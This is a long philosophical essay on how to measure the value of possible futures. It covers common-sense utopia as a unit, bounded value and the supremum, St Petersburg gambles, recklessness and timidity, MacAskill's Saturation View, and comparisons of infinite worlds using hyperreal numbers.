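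This scale makes some disagreements easier to state. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, common-sense intuition favours a guaranteed utopia over a 0.1% chance of any better future, however good, with extinction otherwise. If that is right, no future is worth more than 1,000 utopias. MacAskill and Moorhouse also report an intuitive preference for utopia over a 10% chance of a truly best-case future, which would mean that such a future is worth less than ten utopias. They conclude that this intuition is mistaken. To show that, they need only one achievable future worth more than ten utopias, and they don't have to identify a best future.

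MacAskill suggests that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be small compared with the step from utopia to the best feasible futures. This can be restated in the same way, since it is enough for some achievable future to be much further above utopia than utopia is above today's world.

To use utopia as a unit, we have to say how long it lasts. The description gives the number of people alive at any time but not the number of years. If value depends on total happiness, a utopia that lasts a billion years is worth a thousand utopias that last a million years each.

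Even a unit of fixed length doesn't show how much better things could be. A future worth three utopias might be three quarters as good as the best achievable future, or a trillionth as good, or there might be no best one. The score is enough to choose between that future and one worth two utopias, but not to estimate what share of humanity's potential would be lost, which was the purpose of MacAskill's F.

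A fixed unit also doesn't settle how to combine moral views that disagree. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three equally likely views. If we give a best feasible future a value of 1 on every view, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on one view and 0.8 on each of the others. The average is about 0.53, so a best feasible future is worth about 1.9 utopias. But if we change only the unit, and give utopia a value of 1 on every view, a best feasible future is worth 10,000 on one view and 1.25 on each of the others, for an average of about 3,334 utopias.

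In the comments on their summary, MacAskill says that it would be "a big mistake" to assume that the difference between 0 and 100% matters equally on every view. The essay explains why using the example of the 1920s discovery that the affectable universe was far larger than astronomers had thought. On views on which scale matters, the best feasible future turned out to be vastly better than it had seemed. If that future is still assigned a value of 1, everything of a familiar size becomes over a billion times less important on those views. It would be absurd to give such views almost no weight in ordinary decisions just because the universe is bigger than we thought.

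Using common-sense utopia as the unit avoids this problem, because its size doesn't depend on how much of the universe we can reach. But to average the three views this way, we have to assume that the difference between utopia and extinction matters equally on all of them. Someone who cares about the number of happy people and someone who thinks a hundred billion is plenty could reasonably disagree about whether it does.

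## Bounded value and limits that are never reached

Someone who thinks that a hundred billion happy people is plenty may believe that value is bounded, meaning that no possible future is worth more than some fixed finite amount. The values of futures would then have a finite supremum, and we could measure futures against it even if none reached it. The main arguments for a bound come from decision theory, because some gambles are very hard to rank if value has no limit.

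### Gambles without a ceiling

The lottery that gave Jove world 2 with probability 1/2, world 4 with probability 1/4 and so on is what decision theorists call the St Petersburg gamble. Its expected value is infinite, but so is that of a half chance of playing it, or of a version with every prize doubled. Ord reports that many theorists therefore think it irrational to allow unbounded value, though he prefers to use hyperreal expectations, which differ between these gambles.

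The gamble also seems to be better than itself. Suppose two people each hold a ticket for a separate St Petersburg gamble. Whatever finite prize the first ticket wins, its owner should want to swap that prize for the second ticket, which still has infinite expected value. So the second ticket is better than every possible result of the first, even though the two tickets are equally good before the draws.

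Diminishing returns are not enough to prevent infinite expected values. Suppose the value of a future rises by only 1 each time the number of happy people in it doubles. A lottery that offers 2², 2⁴, 2⁸ and so on happy people, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, has prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, so its expected value is infinite. Value must have an upper limit to rule out such lotteries.

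*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) raises a similar problem using only finite expectations. God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and makes her only 0.1% less likely to get them. After 50,000 exchanges, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ more years, and she will almost certainly die that night.

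Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it ranks an arbitrarily small chance of some enormous prize above any sure thing, however good. They call it timid if it sometimes rules out accepting a slightly lower chance of winning, however much bigger the prize becomes. If every exchange improves the woman's position, and "better than" is transitive, her last ticket is better than her first. So any theory that keeps transitivity has to be either reckless or timid.

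If value has no ceiling, people who rank gambles by expected value will give up any sure thing for a small chance of a good enough prize. For any probability p above zero, some prize is more than 1/p times as good as the sure thing, so a chance p of that prize has higher expected value. If value has a ceiling, making a future ten times as long will eventually add too little value to make up for a 0.1% lower chance of getting it.

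Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite value. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are very confident, but not certain, that nobody can produce an infinitely good outcome. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything they had on looking for a way to produce one instead of on building a utopia.

Paul Christiano proves in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) that the difficulty does not depend on calculating expected values. He assumes an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before. He also assumes that no gamble is better than itself, and that replacing every possible result of a gamble with something better makes the gamble better.

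To see the conflict, suppose the prizes are worth 0, 1, 3, 9 and so on, and a lottery gives them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Suppose we then replace each prize with an even chance of the next one up, and 0 otherwise. Each replacement is an improvement, just as an even chance of 3 is better than 1 for certain. The new lottery gives 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, 3 with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 and so on, and it gives 0 the other half of the time. These are the same prizes and probabilities as in the original lottery, so the original lottery is better than itself, which is a contradiction.

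The problem is worse if outcomes can also be bad without limit, because whether a lottery seems better than nothing can then depend on how we group the numbers we add. Suppose the results are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each result by its probability gives about 0.5, −0.75, 1.13, −1.69 and so on. The lottery seems worse than nothing if we pair these numbers from the beginning, since every pair has a negative sum, but better than nothing if we leave the first number by itself and pair up the rest, since every group is then positive.

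Commenters on Christiano's post suggested keeping value unbounded and excluding these lotteries. Perhaps people can only consider finitely many outcomes at once, or perhaps enormous outcomes are always unlikely enough to keep expected values finite. The second suggestion is more promising, but it requires an explanation of why the probabilities fall so fast, and our uncertainty about physics doesn't guarantee that they do.

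Unbounded value therefore conflicts with rules that seem obvious for ordinary gambles. But this conflict does not explain why an extra happy life should be worth less when many others already exist. Christiano admits that unbounded utilities are a matter of what people prefer, so it is not clear that people can simply reject unbounded utilities.

Beckstead and Thomas also consider people who think value has no limit but are extremely averse to risk. The numbers these people use to rank gambles could have a ceiling even though value does not. The distinction between value and these numbers disappears on MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale, because they define the value of a future by the gambles that are exactly as good as it.

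### Measuring against the supremum

Let S be the supremum (least upper bound) of the values of a set of futures, and let ε (epsilon) be any positive number. A future X is within ε of the supremum if its value, v(X), is at least S − ε. However small ε is, at least one future is within ε of S. Otherwise S − ε would also be an upper bound, and S would not be the least upper bound.

We can use the supremum S in the fraction formula in place of the benchmark's value. If extinction is worth 0 and S is 1, any future within 0.1 of the supremum scores at least 90%. The definition by gambles needs a small change, because no gamble can offer the supremum as a prize if no future reaches it. We can instead use a series of gambles with prizes whose values approach S. For example, a future worth 0.5 is as good as a gamble between extinction and a prize worth 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999 when the probability of winning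 is about 0.556, 0.505 or 0.5005, respectively. These probabilities approach 0.5, the score the formula gives.

One function with a ceiling of 1 is v(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k), where x is the number of flourishing star systems, e is about 2.718, and the constant k determines how quickly value levels off. A future with k flourishing star systems is worth 0.63, one with 2k is worth 0.86, and one with 3k is worth 0.95. No finite number of star systems gives a value of exactly 1. Getting within 0.1 of the ceiling takes about 2.3k star systems, within 0.01 takes about 4.6k, and within 0.001 takes about 6.9k.

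How close a civilisation is to the ceiling depends almost entirely on k. The third column of this table is for 10¹¹ star systems, roughly the number in the Milky Way. The last column is for 10²², Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimate of the number of stars we could affect.

| k | One star system | 10¹¹ star systems | 10²² star systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 10¹¹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.63 | almost 1 |
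| 10²² | 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.63 |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |

A civilisation that flourishes around one star and never leaves it achieves most of the possible value if k is 1, but about a hundred-billionth of it if k is 10¹¹.

The supremum over all possible worlds is 1 in every row, but the supremum over achievable futures is the number in the last column, which is also a maximum because we can affect only finitely many star systems. Suppose k is 10³⁰ and half of the star systems we could affect end up flourishing. This future has only 5 × 10⁻⁹ of the supremum over all possible worlds, but half of the achievable maximum. The second fraction measures how much of humanity's potential the future realises. When k is far below 10²², the two fractions are nearly the same.

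People's views about gambles put limits on k. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. Someone who prefers the guarantee must think that one flourishing star system is worth at least about 0.00001, so k can be at most about 100,000. Someone who thinks that utopia is more than half as good as the best possible future needs a k below 1.44. Few people have intuitions about such gambles reliable enough to choose between these values of k, yet the score of one flourishing star system is 0.001% with the first and over 50% with the second.

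### What a ceiling costs

When value is close to its ceiling, even an enormous amount of extra happiness adds almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails gives an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails gives an hour and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the first bet is better, because the extra second of misery matters more than the extra years of happiness.

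The ceiling also determines when the woman with the ticket should stop accepting the devil's offers. If x years of happy life are worth 1 − exp(−x/100), she should accept the first three offers and refuse the fourth, which would raise her prize from 1,000 years to 10,000 but lower her chance of winning by 0.1%.

Her caution may sound sensible because she already has a lot to lose, so Beckstead and Thomas describe a case with much less to lose. A raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Suppose we change it so that a win saves 10,000, except that one win in 100 goes wrong and saves only 999. We change it again so that a win saves 100,000, or 998 if it goes wrong. Each change seems to be a clear improvement. After a thousand changes, a win that goes wrong saves nobody, and any other win saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people.

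A timid theory may imply that the final raffle is no better than the original. It would then have to reject one of the changes, even though each change saves ten times as many people in 99 out of 100 wins and only one fewer in the remaining win. That is hard to believe, because the billionth person saved has as much to lose by dying as the first.

Long shots can still be the better bet even if value is bounded. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe a long and splendid past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the historians are right, total value is already near its upper bound, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, might therefore be better.

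What happens in distant galaxies can matter in the same way. Suppose a universe with x flourishing star systems has value 1 − exp(−x/k), and that under certain conditions ours already contains 40k such systems that we can't affect. We can either add any number of systems under those conditions, or create 40k under other conditions, which are ten trillion times less likely and in which the universe is otherwise empty. Under the first conditions, the value is already within 10⁻¹⁷ of its upper limit, so adding systems can increase it by less than that. The second option has over 20,000 times the expected value of the first. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every timid theory has implications like this unless it discounts what happens far away.

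Even people who are fairly sure that value is bounded may have to act as if it were not. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. They assume that she ranks gambles by expected utility, that each theory she takes seriously does too, and that she prefers one option to another whenever at least one of these theories ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. Her utilities must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. For example, if she gives a weight of 0.99 to the exponential view with k = 1 and 0.01 to the view that every star system counts equally, she values x star systems at 0.99 × (1 − exp(−x)) + 0.01x. This value has no upper bound, because the second term grows without limit as x increases.

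She could avoid this by acting only on the theory she finds most likely. But if she thought two theories almost equally likely, she would have to ignore one of them. Beckstead and Thomas reasonably take their result as a possible objection to treating moral uncertainty like any other risk.

### A ceiling on the universe or on what we add

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if many different futures are close to the best on that view, and "fussy" if few are. They argue that whether a ceiling on value makes a view easygoing depends on what the ceiling applies to.

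Linear views put no ceiling on value and count each parcel of resources separately. On these views, a nearly ideal future has to use most of the galaxies we can reach, and in almost exactly the right way. Some arrangement of matter produces the most value for the resources it uses, whether it is a planet that lasts for ages or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. If nearly all other arrangements are less than half as good, a universe full of free and happy people could still miss most of the achievable value.

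If the ceiling is low enough, quantity can make up for inefficiency. Suppose k is 1 and people get only a hundredth of the possible value from each star system. A thousand settled systems would then count as much as ten flourishing ones, and together they would be worth 0.99995.

But Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. For example, suppose the value of the universe is x/(1 + x), where humanity's full potential would add 1 to x and the rest of the universe adds a million. Achieving half our potential then adds half as much value as achieving all of it, to within a millionth. So despite its ceiling, the view is linear in practice and as fussy as other linear views.

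This argument is not valid for every curve. With the function 1 − exp(−x/k), a fixed amount of value elsewhere shrinks the value of everything we might add by the same factor. Our options then compare exactly as they would in an otherwise empty universe. If k is 1, one flourishing star system still achieves 63% of what 10²² would add, however many happy aliens there are, as long as their number is finite. So a ceiling on the value of the whole universe doesn't have to make a view linear in practice. (The earlier case of the distant galaxies was different because they flourished only under some of the conditions.)

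Another way to keep the rest of the universe out of the calculation is to put the ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes. A view that does this can prefer an option that is worse for the universe. Suppose other civilisations have either 0 or 5 flourishing star systems, with equal probability. One plan adds 10 star systems in either case. Another adds 16 if the others have none and 6 if they have 5. The first plan gives the universe an even chance of 10 or 15, while the second gives it an even chance of 11 or 16, which is clearly better. But if a difference of x star systems is worth 1 − exp(−x/5), the first plan has an expected value of 0.86 and the second 0.83. Moorhouse and MacAskill count this kind of result as a major problem for difference-making views.

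### Adding up goods and bads

A bounded view also needs a rule for futures that contain both good and bad things. Suppose g is the amount of good, b is the amount of bad, and f is a function that levels off. Joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good and then applies f, so the future's value is f(g − b). Separate aggregation applies f to each and then adds the results, so the value is f(g) + f(−b).

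Joint and separate aggregation can disagree about simple choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a mixed future, with 10 units of good and 1 of bad, to a future with 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose value follows the exponential function with k = 1, and bads mirror goods, so that f(−1) is −0.63. Joint aggregation gives the mixed future f(9), or 0.9999, and the other f(5), or 0.993, so the mixed future is better. Separate aggregation gives the mixed future f(10) + f(−1), or about 0.37, so it is much worse than the other.

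Separate aggregation makes tiny amounts of bad extremely important. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that common-sense utopia around one star is at least halfway to the ceiling, and that the function treats goods and bads symmetrically. They then imagine a civilisation that fills 10²² star systems, with one part in 10²² of what it produces being bad. That adds up to a whole star system of bads, which costs at least half of the possible value. With k = 1, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads −0.63, so the future scores only 0.37. For comparison, one part in 10²² of the world's wealth of $400 trillion is about four millionths of a cent. (Moorhouse and MacAskill print "less than one ten millionth of a cent", which would be right for a dollar.)

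This extreme result depends on a ceiling low enough that one star system gets halfway to it. If k is 10²¹ instead, a future in which a fifth of all star systems flourish and a fiftieth of all star systems are equally bad is worth about 0.86 − 0.18 = 0.68, so the view is fairly easygoing even with separate aggregation. But common-sense utopia then scores only 10⁻²¹, so the view no longer fits the intuition that made a ceiling attractive. It would also be a strange coincidence if value levelled off at about a tenth of the stars we happen to be able to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly reply that views with a high ceiling lack motivation.

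Joint aggregation tolerates far more bad, but a small change in the balance can have a very large effect. A future with a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to cancel them out has the same value as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star raises that value to 0.63 under joint aggregation with k = 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a small addition to such a mixed future could make it mostly great, and it is hard to disagree.

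"No Easy Eutopia" concludes that the only easygoing views are a narrow group that aggregate goods and bads jointly and set a low upper limit on the value of the difference humanity makes. If there is no limit on how bad things can be, or only a very large one, such views may also favour human extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one.

### The Saturation View

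The bounded views so far treat the ceiling as a limit on quantity. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill describes a theory he developed with Christian Tarsney, in which the ceiling comes from the variety of possible experiences. He asks us to compare a world of very different people who all have excellent lives with an equally large world in which everyone is an exact copy of the happiest of them. Total and average happiness are higher in the second world, but MacAskill thinks the first is better.

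Leibniz's remark about a thousand copies of Virgil is convincing only if one person owns them all, but MacAskill offers a way to extend it to separate lives. Some philosophers judge a world by asking how good it would be for one person to live through all the lives in it. Most of us would not choose to repeat the same wonderful experience endlessly, even if we never got bored, so we might prefer variety across lives too. But no one actually lives all these lives, and having duplicates doesn't make a life any worse for the person living it.

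On the Saturation View, every experience belongs to a type, such as a particular kind of joy or awe. The types form a landscape in which similar ones are close together. A happy experience adds intensity to its own place and to those nearby, in proportion to how good it is. Illumination at each place rises with intensity, but more and more slowly, towards a ceiling. The value of a world is its total positive illumination minus the illumination from bad experiences, which MacAskill calculates separately.

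MacAskill illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid in which a cell with intensity x has an illumination of x/(x + 1). Suppose an experience worth 4 belongs in a corner cell and spreads its intensity equally over that cell and its three neighbours. Each of the four cells then has an intensity of 1 and an illumination of 1/2, so the total illumination is 2. An exact duplicate raises each cell's illumination to 2/3, which adds about 0.67 to the total. A different experience worth 4 in the opposite corner adds about 1.67, because it illuminates three dark cells and overlaps with the first experience only in the centre. Copies of one experience can never bring the total to 6, while a varied world can get as close to 9 as we like.

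This gives the woman with the devil's ticket a reason to stop. At some point, ten times as much happiness would consist almost entirely of near-copies of experiences that are already plentiful. Readers who think each copy matters as much as the original will reject this reason, but it is less arbitrary than choosing a value of k.

In the appendix, MacAskill defines the value of a world w as:

V(w) = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

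Here I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experiences at place s, and φ is the curve that turns intensity into illumination, which approaches 1. C(s) is the most value available at s, and μ measures the size of each part of the landscape. The total of C over the landscape is finite, so V has an upper bound.

The appendix considers only worlds with a finite number of experiences, each of finite value. The intensity is therefore finite everywhere, and since MacAskill takes φ to be strictly increasing, φ never reaches 1. Another good experience always increases V, so V has a supremum but no maximum among these worlds.

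If infinite intensity counts as full illumination, a world with infinitely many experiences can reach the ceiling by having infinite intensity everywhere. MacAskill calls this a "perfect world", and it would be a best possible world. He leans towards using hyperreal numbers for intensity instead, so that another good experience still makes an infinitesimal improvement. Perfect worlds would then share the highest ordinary score, but some would be better than others and none would be best.

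If only finitely many futures are achievable, one of them is best on this view too, but it may be far below the supremum. MacAskill suspects that getting close would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. He also suggests that illumination might rise almost in proportion to intensity until there are enormous numbers of near-copies. In ordinary cases, the view would then agree closely with adding up happiness. Working out what fraction of the supremum a future achieves would require estimating the size of the landscape and how quickly it fills up, which is at least as hard as estimating k.

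### Replies about distant lives and suffering

The Saturation View is not separable, so which option is better can depend on people the choice doesn't affect. Whether we should create a certain kind of life might depend on how many ancient Egyptians or distant aliens lived in the same way. MacAskill replies that any view that values variety must have this feature. He also thinks it would rarely matter, because each experience affects only a tiny part of the landscape, and the values of two populations add up if they affect different parts. He thinks it would be natural to prefer creating something new if trillions of exact copies of an Egyptian society had already existed.

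This is a good answer for a finite universe, but an infinite one may already contain every kind of experience in infinite numbers. One reader of a summary of Forethought's *The Saturation View* objected that nothing would then matter, so murdering people would not make the world worse. MacAskill admits that our world may be like this. If intensities are hyperreal, preventing a murder would still improve the world, but only infinitesimally.

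The same reader objected that, on this view, giving one person the first sweet anyone had ever tasted could be better than giving perfect bliss to any number of people, if that kind of bliss was already common enough. MacAskill can reply that this would happen only after astronomical numbers of similar experiences. But someone in misery gains just as much from bliss however many others have already had it, so the rarity of such a situation does not make the conclusion much easier to accept.

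MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view comes from very bad worlds. By default, he treats bad experiences like good ones, so additional suffering matters less and less once there is enough similar suffering. This implies that in some situations it would be right to add any amount of such suffering to create one life barely worth living. In *No Easy Eutopia*, he and Moorhouse had found any meaningful limit on badness implausible for much the same reason.

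MacAskill now replies that every view with a lower limit has this problem if it ranks gambles by expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. An act would add one life barely worth living to the empty universe, or a trillion lives of suffering to the other. If the second universe's value is close enough to the lower limit, the act has a positive expected value. MacAskill suggests setting the limit astronomically low so that such cases almost never arise, but he accepts that they remain possible in principle.

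The supremum can serve as a benchmark if value has only an upper limit, so the badness of suffering could be unlimited. MacAskill rejects unlimited badness because even the smallest chance of enough suffering could then outweigh any amount of happiness. For example, a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering would be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss plus a tiny chance of enough lives just barely not worth living. The chance could be one in Graham's number, which has too many digits to write out.

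## Comparing futures of infinite value

If value has no upper limit, some futures may be infinitely good, and we can't tell them apart by their ordinary totals. A future worth 1 unit every year forever and one worth 2 units every year forever both add up to infinity, so both would count as best, even though the second is better in every year. Neither is a usable benchmark, because infinity divided by infinity is undefined.

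In *Infinite Ethics*, Nick Bostrom worries that the world may already be infinite. He thinks space probably goes on forever, and if it does, there are almost certainly infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones. We can add or remove only a finite amount of happiness, which doesn't change an infinite total. The total amounts of good and bad would therefore be the same whether we prevented a famine or caused one.

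Subtracting the bad from the good doesn't help, because the result again depends on how we group the lives. The sum is infinitely good if we group two happy lives with each miserable one, and infinitely bad if we do the reverse.

Bostrom calls the result infinitarian paralysis. Any positive probability that the world is infinite is enough to cause it, because the expected total value is then infinite or undefined whatever we do. Even a ceiling on value would not remove the problem, because a world with infinite happiness would already be at the ceiling.

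### Comparing gains with losses

In 1997, Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed comparing infinite worlds location by location, where the locations might be people or times. Under their simplest principle, if two worlds have the same locations and one has more value over every finite set of them, that world is better. A world with value 2 at every location is therefore better than a world with value 1 at every location. But the principle can't rank the first world against one with value 3 at the second location and 1 everywhere else, because the world with the 3 has more value at the second location taken alone.

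They therefore strengthened the principle. One world is better than another if we can enlarge any finite set of locations until that world is ahead by some fixed amount, and it stays at least that far ahead however many more locations we add. The world of 2s is ahead by at least 1 over any set of three or more locations, so it is better.

Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, prove that this principle is equivalent to a much simpler one. We subtract one world from the other at each location, then add up the gains and losses separately. Moving from the world of 1, 3, 1, 1, ... to the world of 2s gains 1 at every location except the second, where it loses 1. The infinite gains exceed the loss of 1, so the move is an improvement. This is close to Rubio's method of subtracting item by item.

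Joel Hamkins and Barbara Montero objected with the example of an infinite football team. The players' talents are the whole numbers in both directions, …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, and a trainer raises the talent at every position by 1. The team then has the same talents as before, shifted by one position. Hamkins and Montero conclude that the training achieved nothing, even though there are infinite gains and no losses, which suggests the team should be better.

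Lauwers and Vallentyne reply with a team of beginners who all have a talent of 0. Raising one player to 1 improves the team, because its total talent rises from 0 to 1. Raising all the others to 1 surely doesn't make it worse, so raising everyone by 1 improves the team. Which of two finite teams has more talent depends only on the differences between their players at each position. If that is also true of infinite teams, the same training must improve the first team too. Hamkins and Montero could reject this step, but they would have to explain why an identical improvement at every position helps one team and not the other.

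A harder question is what to count as a location. James Cain's *Infinite Utility* shows that comparing worlds person by person can give the opposite answer to comparing them time by time. Suppose there are infinitely many immortal people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and person n is happy until year n and miserable forever after. In any year, only finitely many people are miserable and infinitely many are happy, but every person is happy for a finite time and then miserable forever. If we swap happiness and misery, the new world is worse in every year and better for every person. Wilkinson's *Infinite aggregation* (2020) points out that no theory can hold both that improving every region of space and time makes a world better and that improving every person's life does. He argues that using people as the locations also leads to serious problems. It still seems the more natural choice for someone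 who cares about happiness, because people are the ones who experience it.

Comparing gains with losses also leaves many worlds unranked. For example, one world might have a value of 4 in odd years and 0 in even years, while another has 3 in odd years and 2 in even years. Moving from the first to the second loses 1 in every odd year and gains 2 in every even year, so the gains and losses are both infinite. Vallentyne and Kagan can rank these worlds only by using the order of the years, which lets them compare unbroken stretches of time.

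Even a complete ranking would not measure fractions. It would put 2 a year above 1 a year but not show that 1 a year is half as good. Bostrom points out that we also need to know how much better one future is than another to choose between gambles. If one act leads to a middling future for certain and another leads to either a better or a worse one, we have to know how much better and how much worse.

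### Giving infinite futures different numbers

Ord supplies the amounts using hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite numbers. Bostrom discusses an early version of the method, which he credits to Ord, and the economist Marcus Pivato explored it in detail in 2008.

The method begins with running totals. These are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on for a future worth 1 a year, and 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on for a future worth 2 a year. Neither list approaches an ordinary number, but each represents a hyperreal number. Ord calls the first number ω (omega). It is larger than every ordinary number. For example, it is larger than a million, which is represented by a million repeated forever, because the running total exceeds a million at every position after the millionth.

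Two lists represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. A set that leaves out only finitely many positions is always large, so the first few entries of a list never matter. For sets that leave out infinitely many positions, such as the even ones, we need further rules:

- Of any set of positions and the set of all the others, exactly one is large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
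- The positions that two large sets share form a large set.

A choice of large sets that follows all these rules is called a free ultrafilter. It also orders the numbers, since one number is bigger than another if its list has the higher entry at a large set of positions.

We do arithmetic one position at a time. Doubling 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, so a future worth 2 a year has a total of 2ω. Dividing ω by 2ω gives 1/2 at every position, which is the ordinary number 1/2. So if extinction is worth 0 and the benchmark is 2 a year, a future worth 1 a year has exactly half the benchmark's value. A gamble with equal chances of the benchmark and extinction has an expected value of ω, so the definition by gambles gives the same score.

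Suppose that the future worth 1 a year loses its first unit and becomes 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on. Its running totals are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is ω − 1. Dividing by ω gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, or 1 − 1/ω. Since 1/ω is infinitesimal, losing the unit makes the future worse, but by less than any positive percentage. The method uses running totals instead of yearly values so that this loss still counts. The yearly values 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on and 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on differ only at the first position, so they would be equal if we treated them as hyperreal numbers.

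Finite differences can also determine which act is better when outcomes are uncertain. In one of Bostrom's examples, one act is certain to lead to a future worth ω + 2. Another leads to a future worth ω with probability p and to one worth ω + 3 otherwise, so its expected value is ω + 3(1 − p). The gamble is better if p is below a third, just as it would be if ω were 1,000.

Some infinite futures are infinitely better than others. Suppose a civilisation follows Freeman Dyson's hibernation plan and is awake only in years 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each waking year is worth 1. It is awake for 20 of its first million years. Its total value is infinite but grows only logarithmically. Ord calls such a value "quite an impoverished infinity", and it is an infinitesimal fraction of ω.

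### Fractions without a maximum

Hyperreal numbers let us compare a future with an infinitely good benchmark, but they don't give us a best future to use as that benchmark. Adding 1 to any hyperreal number gives a bigger one. A future worth 1 a year scores 1/2 against a benchmark of 2 a year and 1/1,000 against one of 1,000 a year. If value could start at 1 and double every year, the total would be 2^ω − 1, and a future worth 1 a year would achieve only an infinitesimal fraction of it.

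Against a benchmark of ω, finite futures worth 5 and 50 score 5/ω and 50/ω, whereas with ordinary infinity they both scored 0, so we can now tell from the scores that the second is ten times as good as the first. But to keep defining scores by gambles, we have to allow infinitesimal probabilities of getting the benchmark.

A best future can exist even when total value is infinite. If no year can be worth more than 2, then a future worth 2 every year is best, because no other future is better in any year. A best future fails to exist only if the value of a year has no maximum, either because a year can be worth any amount or because it can be worth any amount below 2 but not 2 itself.

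When value was bounded, we could use a supremum if there was no maximum. With hyperreal values, there may be no supremum either. Every nonempty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound, but some sets of hyperreals with upper bounds do not. For example, the set of all finite hyperreals has upper bounds, such as ω, because every positive infinite number is larger than every finite one. But it has no least upper bound. A least upper bound u could not be finite, because u + 1 would be a larger finite number. It could not be infinite either, because u − 1 would also be infinite, and so would be a smaller upper bound.

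Suppose the possible futures have the finite values 1, 2, 3 and so on. The hyperreals include many numbers greater than all of these, such as ω, ω − 1 and ω/2, but give no reason to use one of them as the benchmark rather than another. If a future's score is its value divided by the benchmark, a future worth a million scores 1,000,000/ω when the benchmark is ω, and twice as much when it is ω/2.

Moving to the hyperreals can remove an existing supremum. Among ordinary numbers, the values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on have a supremum of 1. Among the hyperreals, 1 − 1/ω is also above all of them, as are 1 − 2/ω and 1 − 3/ω, so there is no longer a least upper bound. We could get the supremum back by rounding each finite number to the nearest ordinary one, which Ord allows. But the score of 1 − 1/ω would then round to 1, and losing a year would again seem to make no difference.

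Ord acknowledges a related difficulty with his method. He adds up the value of the years as far as position ω, but stopping at ω/2 would also include every finite year, and there is no smallest infinite number at which to stop. The choice of stopping point matters less when we express one future's value as a fraction of another's. For example, a future worth 1 a year is half as good as one worth 2 a year wherever we stop.

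### Where the answer depends on our choices

Many different choices of large sets follow the rules for an ultrafilter, and some fractions depend on the choice. Suppose a civilisation flourishes in year 1, lies dormant in years 2 and 3, flourishes in years 4 to 7, lies dormant in years 8 to 15, and so on, each stretch twice as long as the last. A flourishing year is worth 1 and a dormant one 0. At the end of each dormant stretch, the civilisation has flourished for exactly a third of the years. By the end of each later flourishing stretch, that share has risen to about two thirds. Compared with a future worth 1 every year, this one could therefore be worth anything from about a third to about two thirds as much, depending on which sets of positions count as large.

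Ord suggests treating a claim as definitely true only if it is true on every ultrafilter. By this standard, this civilisation definitely achieves more than a quarter of the benchmark's value, but it is indefinite whether it achieves more than half. That seems a fair description, since nothing about the civilisation favours one stopping point over another.

The order in which we add things up can matter even more. Bostrom imagines an infinite hotel in which two of every three rooms have a happy guest, worth 1, and the third has a guest worth 0. The total is about two thirds of ω. The guests can swap rooms, leaving no one better or worse off, so that only one room in three has a happy guest. This halves the total to about a third of ω.

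Any method of comparing infinite futures must either ignore some improvements or let an infinite reordering change a future's value. *Infinity in ethics* (Vallentyne, 2001) describes this conflict using two sequences. The first alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The second is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which is better at the first time and the same at every later time. But the second is also a reordering of the first, since we can get it by moving each 0 two places later, the first 1 one place earlier and every other 1 two places earlier. So if reordering can't change the value, the improvement at the first time makes no difference.

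If the locations of value are times, their order can reasonably matter, because time already has an order. People have no such order, and a utilitarian who thinks everyone counts equally should be uncomfortable if a world's value depends on who lives next to whom.

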